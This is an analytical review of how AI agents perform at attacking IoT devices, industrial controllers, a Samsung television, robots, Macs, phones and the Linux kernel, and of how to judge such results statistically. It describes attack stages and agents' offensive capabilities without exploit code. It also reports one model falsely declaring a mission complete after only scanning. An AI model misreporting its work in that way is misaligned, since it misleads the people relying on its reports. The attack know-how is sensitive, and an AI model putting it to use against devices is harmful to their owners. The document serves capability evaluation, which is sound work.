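How well a result carries over to an embedded device depends partly on the type of attack. Most servers have x86 processors, while routers, cameras and televisions usually have ARM or MIPS chips. An exploit that makes a program run the attacker's own code contains instructions for one kind of processor and often relies on where the program keeps its data in memory, so an agent has to rebuild it for a different chip. An attack that gets past a faulty login check, however, may work unchanged.

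A program on an embedded device may need a radio, a camera sensor or a storage chip, which it controls through drivers that only one maker uses. Without these parts, an emulator may fail to start the vulnerable program, or may start it in a state that wouldn't occur on a customer's device. A container that leaves out a maker's own driver also hides any flaw in that driver that an agent could use to gain root access.

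An agent that can run code on a device may still be unable to use its usual tools. Some manufacturers configure their devices to run only programs the manufacturer has signed, or keep the system files on read-only storage. The device may also have too little memory for a debugger or Python, both of which test containers often include.

Crashes are also harder to study on a device. In a container, the agent can usually read an error message, examine the program's memory and try again. A crashed device may stop responding, which looks much like a lost connection. *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this kind of visibility helps agents, though in writing firmware rather than attacking it. Eight models worked on 598 tasks for small circuit boards. They passed 79.9% when they saw only the compiler's messages and 80.8% when they could also read the text that the running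 firmware printed. When they could change the inputs and inspect the components, they passed 89.1%. An attacker with only a network connection to a device probably sees less than the agents could in that last condition.

Resetting a device takes work because changes to its stored data can survive a restart. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on four commercial programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and heaters in factories. Before every run, their software restored the controller's stored values, read them back and checked that the controller was in its normal running mode. If a check failed, the run did not start. The researchers also limited agents to ten successful operations a second, because heavier traffic can disrupt communication with real controllers. Their 240 runs took 118 hours of controller time. Each controller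 could handle only one run at a time, whereas an evaluator with enough servers can start hundreds of containers at once.

### Targets with no root account

Televisions and routers often run Linux, so an agent can become root on them. Many smaller devices have no equivalent of root. They contain a microcontroller, a single chip with its own processor and memory. *APIOT* (ElZemity, Arief and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one as having 64 to 256 kilobytes of working memory and running one fixed piece of firmware. It has no command line, files, user accounts or barriers between programs, so the agent has no privileges to escalate and an evaluator has no protected file in which to hide a flag.

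A test on such a device needs a different definition of success. Usually, the agent succeeds if it crashes the device or changes a value it should not be able to change, such as the setting that opens a valve.

Crashing a program is much weaker evidence of skill than making it run the attacker's code. In ExploitBench, an agent that only triggers a flaw earns at most 5 of the 16 flags. A crash can still do serious harm, since an attacker may only want to stop a pump's controller. But the outage can be brief, because many microcontrollers have a watchdog, a timer that restarts the chip when its software stops responding. The grader therefore needs a rule for how long the device must stay down for a crash to count.

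An unauthorised change to a controller should not by itself count as a successful attack. Zhou and colleagues counted a success only if the process stayed in the harmful state for 30 seconds. In 137 of their 240 runs, the agent changed a value that the controller used to run its process. In 62 of those 137 runs, the agent still failed to reach its goal, often because the controller's normal logic or safety rules counteracted the change.

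### Sixty-three of 70 missions on vulnerable Zephyr firmware

ElZemity and colleagues tested agents on emulated devices running Zephyr, an open-source operating system for microcontrollers, with firmware they had deliberately made vulnerable. In each mission, the agent had to find the device, attack it, confirm the effect, block the attack and check that the block worked. The attacks mostly exploited faults in the code that reads incoming messages. The agent "patched" a device using tools that set up firewall rules and traffic limits, which filtered the messages sent to it but left the flaw in its firmware.

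The 70 main runs all used the model MiniMax M2.5, which completed 63 missions. The researchers combined three industrial messaging protocols with up to three network layouts, giving seven combinations with ten runs each. The agent succeeded in every run of six combinations, but in only three runs of the seventh, which used the protocol CoAP on a network with three layers. In the failed runs, it crashed the first device within a few turns but could not plan a route to the next one. It gave three empty replies in a row, and the scaffold ended the mission.

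The abstract gives a 90.0% success rate alongside a total of 290 runs, but the rate comes from the 70 main runs. The published counts for all 290 runs give a similar rate of 89.0%, or 258 successes. The 290 include 40 runs on deliberately poor networks, some of which lost a fifth of all messages, and the agent succeeded in all 40.

In another 150 runs comparing five models, 128 succeeded. All five models succeeded every time on the simplest task, which came with hints about the protocol. When the researchers removed the hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 still succeeded in all ten runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 dropped to seven each, so the hints were useful but not essential. However, the paper mentions no change to the tools, one of which was built for sending messages in that protocol, so an agent without hints would still have had a fairly strong clue about which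 protocol to use.

The models differed more clearly on a task with several steps, even with hints. GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 completed it in all ten runs, while GPT-5.4 never did. GPT-5.4 declared the mission complete after two or three scans without attacking anything, so its score is weak evidence of whether it could have carried out the attack.

The scaffold's guardrails were rules that blocked repeated actions, blocked attacks on devices that had already crashed, and moved the agent on to its defensive work once it had tried every target. The agent completed all 30 missions on the simplest network with the rules on and 27 of 30 with them off. If the rules had no effect, all three failures would fall in the same condition by chance about a quarter of the time. The agent also needed about a fifth fewer turns with the rules on, which is more convincing evidence that they helped. It repeated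 itself about equally often in both conditions, but the rules stopped the repetition sooner.

ElZemity and colleagues conclude that the "capability threshold has been crossed" for this class of device, and that a lack of expertise no longer holds attackers back. But they limit this conclusion to the emulated, deliberately vulnerable firmware they tested, and say it is an open question whether the result transfers to hardened products and physical chips. Their evidence supports only this limited conclusion. It does show that an agent can work without a command line to explore, which was unclear because earlier studies of autonomous attacks had used Linux and web targets.

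Some of the targets were small Python programs rather than emulated chips. The emulated board has a fixed network address, so only one copy could run at a time, and the researchers filled larger networks with these programs, which imitated the crash and recovery of a microcontroller. The programs have no microcontroller memory to corrupt and stop only under conditions their designers set. An agent would get no credit for attacking one under the scoring used by He and colleagues. ElZemity and colleagues checked that the programs crashed in the right circumstances, but they do not say how many of the 290 runs involved them.

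The researchers also argue that their results should hold for different processor cores, because the attacks target the code that handles messages and do not depend on the processor. This is plausible for crashes, since the same message will probably crash the same faulty code on a physical chip. The argument is much weaker for attacks that go on to take control, because they depend on the exact layout of memory.

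### Training systems with published answers

*VEXAIoT* (Swinea, Aryal and colleagues, July 2026) reported a higher score. Its two cooperating agents, both using OpenAI's GPT-5.1, succeeded in 247 of 260 attack attempts (95.0%), and most of the attacks took less than a minute. One agent scanned the target, looked up known flaws in its software and planned the attacks. The other chose tools and carried out the attacks, mostly with existing public scripts.

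The targets were two virtual machines made for teaching people to attack computers. One, IoTGoat, imitates a router with flaws from nine of the ten categories on a widely used list of weaknesses in connected devices. The missing category is poor physical protection, which a virtual machine can't have. The agents succeeded in 189 of 200 attempts on IoTGoat and 58 of 60 on the other machine, Metasploitable2. Swinea and colleagues acknowledge that Metasploitable2 was not designed for research on connected devices, and they used only three of its flaws.

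The 260 attempts cover only 13 different attacks, each repeated 20 times. The repetitions show that the agents very reliably carry out an attack that works. Thirteen attempts failed, including seven in which the model refused and five in which it could not get the commands right. But more repetitions would not show whether the agents could exploit a different flaw.

These training systems are also poor guides to unfamiliar products because their designers guarantee that every exercise has a solution. They include the flaws and leave out defences that would stop the attack, and guides to the exercises are public. In one published example, the model mentions IoTGoat by name in its reasoning and picks a denial-of-service script partly because it matches the flaw the exercise is meant to teach. An agent could not choose an attack this way on a commercial product, which has no intended solution.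 The information about the exercise may have come from the model's training data or its instructions.

Swinea and colleagues made other conditions favourable too. Their instructions described the software on the target so that the model would plan only attacks that could run. A third virtual machine simulated a user whose login the agents could intercept. In a real home, an attacker would have to wait for someone to log in.

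The result is still relevant to physical devices. Many old routers and cameras still have default passwords or outdated software with published attacks, and an agent that applies those attacks quickly and cheaply is a problem for their owners. The experiment doesn't measure what proportion of products such an agent could compromise. ReproBench suggests that success is far rarer when the target is a manufacturer's own firmware and the agent has to get it running.

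### What rehosting reproduces

Rehosted firmware is a more realistic target than a training system because its programs come from a commercial product. Bhatt and Reddy (2026) report in a Purdue University poster, *Multi-agent, Multi-protocol IoT Exploitation And Trace Generation*, that agents took over emulated Netgear routers and cameras, in some cases with root access. But the abstract gives no success rates and mentions no test on the physical products.

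Success against a rehosted device is better evidence about the real one when the two closely resemble each other. FirmPilot got a web service running on about half of its firmware images, but Shen and colleagues counted any readable reply to a web request as success, including a login page or an error. Such a reply shows that the service is running but not that it behaves as it would on the router. About a quarter of the images failed while running in the emulator, and most of the other failures happened earlier because the system could not unpack the image or handle its processor type.

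Emulation success also varied by maker. FirmPilot reached a web service on 81% of the images from EnGenius, 30% from D-Link and 13% from AVM. A benchmark that uses only firmware that starts in an emulator will therefore over-represent some makers, and the firmware it leaves out may be easier or harder to attack.

Besides checking for a reply, Shen and colleagues ran a standard collection of router attacks and login checks against all the working images, and people confirmed that 193 of the findings were reproducible. Of these, 30 were known vulnerabilities and 163 were logins that an attacker could get past, typically with a default password. Rehosting therefore preserves enough of some products for published attacks to work.

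The login findings need more care, because FirmPilot has to supply settings that the physical router would keep in its memory. It did this for 1,971 of the working images, using clues in the firmware and a language model. Of the 479,440 settings, 11,781 concerned logins and access. FirmPilot filters out some invented passwords, but a weak login in emulation could still come from a setting that FirmPilot supplied. Shen and colleagues did not compare their rehosted routers with physical ones, and they say that FirmPilot does not fully handle attached hardware or a device's own input and output.

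Zhao and colleagues compared emulation with hardware for small boards. EmbedGym emulates four types of microcontroller together with 41 sensors, displays and other parts. For each of 30 tasks, the researchers ran one working and one faulty program on physical boards. All 30 working programs also worked on the boards, and 29 of the 30 faulty ones failed in the same way as in emulation. The emulator and the hardware therefore agreed on 59 of 60 programs, or 98.3%, though with a sample this small the true rate could be as low as about 91%.

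The one disagreement involved a compass sensor. EmbedGym followed the manufacturer's datasheet, which says the sensor stops updating until the program has read all three of its measurements. The program read only two, so it froze in emulation. The physical board had a cheap copy of the sensor that kept updating anyway, so the program appeared to work.

A disagreement like that matters more in an attack test. Zhao and colleagues built their models from datasheets and existing driver software, and checked programs under ordinary use, such as a button press or a change in temperature. Attackers deliberately send inputs the designers never planned for, and datasheets rarely describe what happens then. Many consumer products also contain chips with no public datasheet. The 98.3% figure shows that emulation can be very accurate when people know the hardware and model it carefully, but it isn't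 an estimate of how often an exploit would carry over to a real device.

### The closest comparison with hardware

No published study appears to have given an agent the same flaw to exploit in an emulator and on the physical device. Zhou and colleagues come closest by running the same tasks, with the same five models, on a software controller and on the four physical ones.

Each agent received the controller's network address, a description of an industrial process and a harmful goal, such as overfilling a tank. It was not told the controller's protocol or which stored values mattered. The agents did not exploit a software flaw, because the controllers were set up to accept changes over the network. For safety, the tanks and heaters were simulated even when the controller was real.

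| | Software controller | Four physical controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 60 | 240 |
| Agent read data from the controller | 60 (100%) | 142 (59.2%) |
| Agent changed a value used in the process | 60 (100%) | 137 (57.1%) |
| Agent held the harmful state for 30 seconds | 30 (50.0%) | 75 (31.3%) |
| Success rate among runs with such a change | 50.0% | 54.7% |

Agents did worse on the physical controllers than in emulation, but almost all of the difference arose before they had read any data. Once an agent had changed a relevant value, it was about as likely to reach its goal on hardware as in emulation.

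The results for individual controllers suggest that unfamiliar protocols, more than physical hardware, were the main obstacle. The software controller and the physical Schneider controller both used Modbus, a common protocol. Agents read data from the Schneider controller in 58 of 60 runs and from the Siemens controller in all 60. On the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers, which use less familiar protocols, they did so in only 12 of 60 runs each. The published counts imply 55 to 59 successes in 120 runs on the Schneider and Siemens controllers, close to the 50% rate in software, but only 16 to 20 in 120 on the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers.

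The effect of the protocol also depended on the model. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 23 of 24 runs on the Siemens and Schneider controllers and in 15 of 24 on the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers. The four weaker models together succeeded in at most five of 96 runs on the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers. A test with a weak model could therefore make physical devices look far safer than they would be against a strong one. The gap between software and hardware may be smaller for models released since these tests.

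Zhou and colleagues had only one controller for each protocol, so they cannot fully separate the protocol's effect from other differences between the products. Their software controller also wasn't an emulated copy of any of the four. The comparison is better evidence of how agents cope with an unfamiliar interface than of whether an exploit built in an emulator works on a chip.

An evaluator could test whether success in emulation carries over by buying a router whose firmware already runs in an emulator and giving the same agent both the physical router and the emulated one. Each attempt would need the same starting access and time limit, and a fresh session so that the agent could not reuse what it had learned. If the agent succeeded only in emulation, the evaluator could try the finished exploit on the physical router. This would show whether the exploit fails on the physical device or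 the agent needed the emulator's better visibility and quicker resets to develop it.

*ALIoTh* (Pironti, Arena and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test a team of agents on a camera, a smart plug and a network gateway, all with known weaknesses. The researchers will measure how long the agents take to run code and to gain root access, although the smart plug may have no root account if it contains a simple microcontroller. The experiments were still under way when the paper appeared in November 2026. The paper describes no emulated versions of the three devices, so the results could show whether agents succeed on these products but not how well success in emulation predicts success on them.

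## Trials on physical devices, beginning with a Samsung television

*Codex Hacked a Samsung TV* (Phan, 2026) describes a trial in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gained root on a physical Samsung television. The security company Calif ran the trial in partnership with OpenAI and published it in April 2026. Lee and Brumley also tried Codex on ExploitBench.

The trial covered only the last stage of an attack. Calif's researchers had already broken into the television's browser with their own exploit. They wanted to know whether Codex could get from the browser to root access if it had a reliable connection to the device and the matching source code. Phan calls this a narrower goal than attacking the television from outside.

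### What Calif supplied

| What Codex received | Work this spared it |
|---|---|
| The ability to run commands inside the browser app | Breaking into the television |
| Samsung's source code for the matching family of firmware | Working out what compiled drivers do |
| A computer that could build programs for the television's ARM processor | Setting up build tools |
| A channel for sending commands and reading the results | Keeping a connection to the device open |
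| A ready-made way to run programs that Samsung had not signed | Getting past one of the television's defences |
| The browser's user account, the kernel version, and lists of drivers and startup settings | Some of the early exploration |

Calif did not supply the flaw or a plan for using it. In that respect the task was harder than those in ExploitGym, which supplies the flaw.

Phan says the researchers did not direct Codex to any particular driver. However, they told it in their opening instructions that the way to root would be either a device driver or a publicly known vulnerability. This was a useful hint, because a television contains a lot of other software. They also told Codex to check that any flaw it considered was present on the live television and reachable from the browser, which an inexperienced attacker might not think to do.

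The source code was probably the most valuable aid after access to the browser. Samsung had released the code, so a real attacker could have used it too. For many routers and cameras, though, an agent would have only compiled programs to study.

### What Codex did and what people did

Codex first narrowed its search to a group of hardware drivers that the browser could use, then read their source code. It found one that gave ordinary programs powers that only the kernel should have. It wrote small test programs to confirm the flaw on the television, then wrote an exploit, ran it there and gained root. Phan says that nobody on the team suggested the method of attack.

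The flaw gave so much access that Codex never had to run code of its choosing in the kernel, which is one of the harder parts of many kernel exploits. Most of Codex's achievement was therefore finding the flaw and recognising what it allowed.

The researchers had to correct Codex several times. One of them questioned a change to the exploit that looked likely to make a loop run out of control. Codex asked the researchers to carry out steps it could have done itself, and it mistook the computer that held the connection for the television. When it had trouble repeating something that had already worked, a researcher told it to do the same thing again. Once, the television froze, and a researcher had to ask what Codex had done.

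Phan writes that Codex "definitely was about to go off-track" without this steering, and that the attack would not have succeeded without the back-and-forth. Of the corrections Phan quotes, the one about the loop gave technical help with the code, and the others kept the agent from stalling or working on the wrong machine. None revealed the flaw or the method. Codex found the flaw and developed most of the exploit, but it did so with human guidance.

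### What Phan's report leaves out

Phan describes one successful session but does not give the number of runs, the success rate, the total time, the cost, the version of the model or the number of corrections. Calif released the exploit and a technical report that Codex wrote at the end, so other researchers can check the flaw, but they cannot tell from these how often Codex would find it again.

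Calif also reports no comparison run without the source code. Such a run would have suggested how far the result applies to products whose makers keep their code private.

Calif's *Codex Hacked a Samsung TV*, a blog version of the same report, adds that the television was an older model with an outdated browser and kernel. An anonymous reader commented on the post that an update had fixed the flaw in 2020 and was still available. Neither version confirms this or mentions any contact with Samsung. If the reader is right, Codex had rediscovered an old flaw, and owners who had installed the update were safe from this attack.

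Phan said the next step was to let an AI carry out the whole attack. Calif's *$ cat bugs.txt*, an index of the company's write-ups, lists no such test on a television through October 2026.

The trial skipped the work of breaking into the browser, and Calif's attack on Chrome gives some idea of how much work that can be. *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes the attack, which combined five vulnerabilities and took Calif's researchers three months of part-time work, even with several AI tools. The television's outdated browser was probably a much easier target, but Phan does not say how long the researchers took to break into it.

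### Three household robots

A month before the television report, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, described tests that began at a much earlier stage. They gave their agent, CAI, only the names of three products (a Hookii lawnmower, a Hypershell powered exoskeleton and a HOBOT window-cleaning robot), without any technical documents. CAI could reach the robots over the local network or by Bluetooth.

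CAI helped find 38 vulnerabilities. It gained root access on the lawnmower and, through the maker's servers, could have sent commands to 267 other mowers. It also found that anyone nearby could send commands to the exoskeleton or the window cleaner without logging in, including commands that control the motors.

CAI didn't have to escalate its privileges to gain root on the mower, because a maintenance service gave full rights to anyone on the network without a password. On the television, Codex started with limited rights and had to find a way to escalate them. An evaluator who recorded only "root on a physical device" would treat the two results as equal. Many of the other findings concerned the makers' phone apps and servers, not the software inside the robots.

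Human operators guided each assessment and stepped in when tests reached the makers' online systems, although the abstract describes the discoveries as automated. Two of the exoskeleton's 12 vulnerabilities come from reading the app's code and have no working exploit to confirm them.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put CAI's total time at about seven hours, against an estimated 33 hours for human experts. They say these times are approximate and that they did not measure them under controlled conditions. A separate human-led team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours.

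Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes both CAI and a security product for robots, so the company benefits if robots look easy to attack. This is a reason to be cautious about the claimed time savings, but it matters less for the missing passwords, which other researchers could check on the same products.

The team tried to contact all three makers, and Hypershell replied that it was not accepting outside security research. The team chose not to request CVE numbers for the 38 vulnerabilities, so anyone building a benchmark like ReproBench from the public catalogue would be unlikely to find them.

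*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that the same agent gained root on a fourth robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid, through a flaw in how it handles Bluetooth commands. Every G1 used the same built-in encryption keys, so the attack could be repeated on other units. This partly answers the common doubt about whether a result from a single device applies to others, but only because the maker made the same mistake in every robot.

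### A new Mac and a team of specialists

The television and the robots had old software or very weak protection. In May 2026, Calif announced an exploit for a much better defended product, a Mac with Apple's M5 chip. The exploit started from an ordinary user account and gained root with Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement switched on. Apple designed this defence, which is partly built into the chip, to stop attacks that misuse memory.

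People did far more of the work here. Three experienced researchers built the exploit with Claude Mythos Preview, which helped find the two flaws and assisted throughout. Calif's account is inconsistent about who discovered the flaws, crediting the researcher Bruce Dang in one place and the model in another. Calif says the model quickly found flaws of a familiar kind but would have had difficulty getting past a new defence without the specialists.

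Calif reported the flaws to Apple. Blazakis, Dang and Maine (2026) say in *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* that Apple fixed them in macOS 26.6, and that it took about five days to get from finding the flaws to a polished exploit. In July they published an explanation of both flaws but withheld the exploit, and invited people, AI agents and mixed teams to build their own.

Matt Suiche, a security researcher, gave the task to an agent running on Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights. The agent reports in *Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026) that after 43 hours of active work over five days, it could change small pieces of kernel memory and read others but had not gained root.

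The agent had an advantage over Calif's team because it started with a published explanation of both flaws. No specialists worked on the exploit with it. The post says Suiche did not steer its technical choices, but Suiche did tell it when an approach was a dead end and suggested looking at the crash logs. Human help of this kind is easy to understate, as with the instruction about drivers in the television trial.

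The two efforts also used different models and targets, so the specialists may not explain the difference in results. Suiche's agent worked mostly on a virtual machine, and it attributed much of its trouble to this. To go further, it needed to find certain addresses in data left over in the kernel's memory. According to the agent, a busy physical Mac would probably have had plenty of such data, while the quiet virtual machine usually had almost none.

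If this is correct, the virtual machine was harder to exploit than a real Mac, and a failure there would understate the danger to the real one. Most concerns about emulation are the opposite, that the emulated target is easier to exploit than the real device. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from the agent that failed. Running the same agent on the physical Mac would test it.

### Phones: an account without root, and root without an agent

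Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) describes an attack on three physical phones, two Google Pixels and an iPhone. The company built a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next. It took over the WeChat messaging account on a phone while the phone was ringing, and the victim did not have to answer. The attacker only needed to be one of the victim's contacts.

This attack started with much less access than the one on the television, and it also ended with less. The worm could read and send messages and make calls as the victim, but it did not gain root. Calif says other flaws it has reported could extend the attack to the whole phone, but the demonstration did not include this.

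Calif credits AI with finding the flaw in July and says AI "can already do most of the work". Calif's staff chose the target and decided how to test it safely. The company does not name the model or say which parts of the exploit the model wrote.

Calif says that finding the flaw and writing the first exploit took about two days. But according to its timeline, the engineers learned of the flaw on 23 July and had the first Android exploit on 30 July. Tencent, which owns WeChat, had banned the researchers' accounts for four of the days in between, so the two-day figure may count only working time. The iPhone exploit followed on 2 August and the finished worm on 11 August.

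Calif told Tencent about the flaw on 24 July, the day after its engineers learned of it. Tencent had blocked the exploit for all users by 28 August. TNW's *Researchers used AI to build a WeChat worm* reports that Tencent confirmed both the flaw and the fix. TNW did not test the exploit, and Calif has withheld its details, so outsiders can be more confident that the flaw was real than that AI did most of the work.

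Codex's step from an app to root on the television has a closer parallel in work on phones. In August 2026, Calif reported that its researcher Lukas Maar had gone from an ordinary Android app to root on five current phones from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and OnePlus. Like Codex, Maar used flaws in code that the makers had added to the system. Calif's summary mentions no AI, so the work isn't evidence about agents, but it does show that current phones also have flaws in their makers' own code. Maar spent a few weeks looking for one strategy that would work on many phones, which is harder than breaking into a single device.

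### Steps that agents have completed separately

Other trials test steps that the television trial did not require. Bishop Fox, a security company, asked Claude to decrypt the firmware of a SonicWall network appliance, a task one of its senior researchers had already done by hand. Claude succeeded with a one-line instruction and occasional human input. Encrypted firmware stopped most of the ReproBench agents that encountered it, so this result suggests what a capable model can do with some help. Claude worked on the firmware file and did not attack a running appliance.

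Agents may also help transfer an attack from one device to another. In Calif's *Learning to Jailbreak an iPhone with Claude (Part 1)*, a researcher used Claude to analyze a leaked iPhone exploit and adapt it to a Mac. Apple had already fixed the flaws, and the researcher wanted to learn how the exploit worked. But similar help could let attackers reuse old exploits on devices that haven't been updated.

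### How the trials compare

| Device | Access and materials | Human part | Attempts and time | Outcome | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung television (Phan) | Commands inside the browser; source code; build machine; a way to run programs | First break-in, set-up, corrections | One success; number of tries and time not given | Root | No contact mentioned |
| Three robots (Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues) | Product names; network or Bluetooth access | Guidance and safety checks | One assessment each; about 7 hours in total | Root on the mower; unauthorised commands on the other two | Hypershell declined to engage |
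| M5 Mac (Calif) | Ordinary account; public source code for the flawed parts | Three specialists | One exploit; about 5 days | Root | Apple fixed the flaws |
| M5 challenge, mostly on a virtual machine (Suiche) | Published explanation of both flaws | Reviewer's comments | One project; 43 hours | Limited control of kernel memory, no root | Calif had already told Apple |
| Three phones (Calif) | A place on the victim's contact list | Choice of target, safe testing, some exploit work | One demonstration; about 3 weeks | Control of WeChat accounts | Tencent blocked the exploit |

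The agents needed the least expert help against the products with the weakest protection. CAI started with little more than a product name, but the robots it attacked often required no password. Mythos Preview worked with three specialists on the M5 Mac, which had some of the strongest defences of any consumer product. Codex falls somewhere in between, because people did a lot of preparation for it and the old device it attacked had a powerful flaw.

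None of these trials gives a success rate. Companies have more reason to publish a successful attack than a failed one, which is partly why Suiche's failure is valuable. Zhou and colleagues did report success rates for physical industrial controllers, but their agents did not have to exploit a software flaw.

Fuller tests may follow. In the abstract for *Agent Smith Gets Hardware*, a July 2026 conference talk, Plogas promised to let agents attack a cheap connected device with "zero human intervention" through its debug port, a connector that engineers use for testing. The abstract gives no results.

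The planned test by Pironti and colleagues should fill more of the gaps, because they intend to report how often attempts succeed and how much text the models process. Their agents will start with a list of the devices and software versions on the network. A human operator can guide the agents when they get stuck, and must approve risky steps such as changing a device's firmware. If the researchers record each intervention, readers will be able to tell which attacks the agents completed alone.

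## What gaining root lets an evaluator conclude

By gaining root on the Samsung television, Codex showed that one agent could complete one part of an attack on one device. Readers usually want to know something broader, such as whether an agent could do the same to their own television. An evaluator can separate the two questions by stating the result with all its conditions. In this case, the full result is that Codex gained root at least once, in an unknown number of sessions, on an older Samsung model, when it could already run commands inside the browser, had the matching source code and had specialists to correct it.

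A claim that drops one of those conditions is a prediction and needs its own evidence. For instance, leaving out the specialists turns the result into a claim about what Codex would do for an unskilled attacker. Evaluators also need to state exactly which rights the agent gained, because an agent that becomes root inside a container may still have no control over the computer that runs the container.

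### How often would it succeed again?

An agent's true success rate is the rate it would show over a large number of attempts under the same conditions. A few attempts give only a rough estimate of that rate, and a confidence interval expresses the uncertainty as a range. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals should include the true rate.

For pass-or-fail tests, a common choice is the Wilson interval. If an agent succeeds k times in n attempts, the interval contains every possible true rate p that meets this condition:

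|k/n − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the typical size of chance variation if the true rate is p, and the factor 1.96 excludes roughly the most extreme 5% of results. With one success in one attempt, the condition becomes 1 − p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)). Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − p gives 1 − p ≤ 3.84p, so p must be at least 1/4.84, or about 21%. A single success is therefore compatible with an agent whose true success rate is anywhere from about 21% to 100%.

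The more familiar error bar uses the observed rate in place of p under the square root. After one success in one attempt, it runs from 100% to 100%, which would mean there was no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this method for small tests, especially where a model gets everything right or everything wrong, and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares several methods on small sets of pass-or-fail data and also chooses the Wilson interval.

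| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 attempt | 100% | 21% to 100% |
| 1 success in 20 attempts | 5% | 1% to 24% |
| 18 successes on 41 flaws | 44% | 30% to 59% |
| No success in 1 attempt | 0% | 0% to 79% |
| No success in 10 attempts | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| No success in 30 attempts | 0% | 0% to 11% |
| No success in 300 attempts | 0% | 0% to 1.3% |

The television trial doesn't support even the interval in the top row, because estimating a success rate requires the number of failures, and Phan does not say how many sessions Calif ran. If the successful session was the only one, the true rate is probably above 21%, but if it followed 19 failures, the rate is probably below 24%.

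Claude Mythos Preview exploited 18 of 41 flaws on ExploitBench, which gives a range of 30% to 59% for its success rate on similar flaws. That range depends on treating the 41 flaws as a random sample, which they were not, because Lee and Brumley chose flaws that qualified for Google's bounty. The score also counts the best of three runs, so the range estimates how often the model would exploit a new flaw of this kind if it had three tries. With ten times as many flaws and the same success rate, the range would narrow to about 39% to 49%.

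Repeating one attack many times, as Swinea and colleagues did, does not narrow the range for a new flaw.

A run of failures can't show that success is impossible. With no successes in n attempts, the Wilson condition simplifies to p ≤ 3.84/(n + 3.84), so ten failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to 28%. An agent with a true rate of 10% would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. A common shortcut puts the upper limit at 3/n, which gives 10% for 30 failures. This is slightly lower than the Wilson limit because the shortcut allows for error on one side only.

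All these intervals assume that the attempts are independent and made under the same conditions. This assumption fails if the agent keeps notes from earlier attempts or the researcher stops as soon as one works.

### OpenAI's Linux kernel run

Chance matters much less in an experiment that OpenAI ran on the Linux kernel in October 2026. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a system in which agents look for flaws, check them, write exploits and draft fixes. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (2026), a Russian news report, the agents first selected 5,034 areas of code to examine, containing about 2.8 million lines, or roughly 7% of the kernel.

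The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reports that the agents identified 2,308 candidate flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them in isolated test environments. They built working exploits for 948 of the flaws, each giving an ordinary user root access, and showed that an attacker could use another 291 to make the kernel leak information. The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 for each flaw with a root exploit.

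The agents wrote root exploits for 948 flaws, which is 41% of the candidates and 55% of the flaws they reproduced. The 41% rate includes 584 candidates that the agents could not reproduce, some of which were probably never flaws. The 55% rate covers only confirmed flaws, so it is closer to what ExploitGym tests, where every flaw is real. Dividing the agents' total of 1,169 root exploits by the number of reproduced flaws gives 68%, but this overstates the success rate because several exploits attacked the same flaw.

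A Wilson interval around the 55% runs only from 53% to 57%, which makes the estimate look more general than it is. The flaws came from code the agents had picked because it affects security and an ordinary user can reach it, so the rate would probably be lower in the other 93% of the kernel.

That selection also makes the result hard to compare with ExploitGym's kernel tasks, where the best model in May succeeded on 11%. ExploitGym's agents had to attack the flaws they were given, whereas OpenAI's agents could choose among the flaws they had found. OpenAI's agents also used a newer model, so the gap between 11% and 55% can't be read as five months of progress.

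OpenAI's July run is a better comparison. A similar system running on GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 kernel flaws for about $514,000. The October run exploited 5.7 times as many but cost 2.4 times as much. The cost per exploited flaw fell from about $3,100 to $1,280, so a larger budget explains only part of the increase.

Before OpenAI reports a flaw to the kernel's maintainers, security researchers review the exploit, the proposed fix and the flaw's estimated severity. According to the Russian report, OpenAI had sent the maintainers hundreds of reports and fixes, starting with the most serious, while the rest were still under review. People had therefore probably not checked all 948 when OpenAI published the number. This matters fairly little for the count, because a privilege escalation test can clearly show whether an ordinary account has gained root's rights. Human review matters more for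 the fixes, since a faulty change to the kernel could affect a great many machines.

The 948 flaws were not all zero-days either. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that people were already discussing about a third of them in public. By the end of the research, the kernel's developers had fixed 61 and were preparing fixes for another 43, partly because other researchers had found the same problems. To measure how well agents find unknown flaws, an evaluator would have to exclude the publicly known ones.

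### From one distribution to the kernel in a device

OpenAI tested the exploits on what it calls "a commonly used Linux distribution", an ordinary desktop system with randomised memory addresses and other standard defences switched on. The result is therefore stronger evidence about everyday computers than a test with those defences off, but its relevance to a router or television is less clear.

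Device makers usually start from an older version of the kernel, remove features they don't need and add drivers for their own hardware. These changes can lower or raise the count. A flaw introduced last year is absent from a five-year-old kernel, and a flaw in a feature the maker removed is harmless on that device. But an old kernel may lack newer defences and still contain flaws that developers have since fixed elsewhere, and the maker's drivers can add more. Codex gained root on the television through a flaw in such a driver, which even a perfect search of the standard kernel would have missed.

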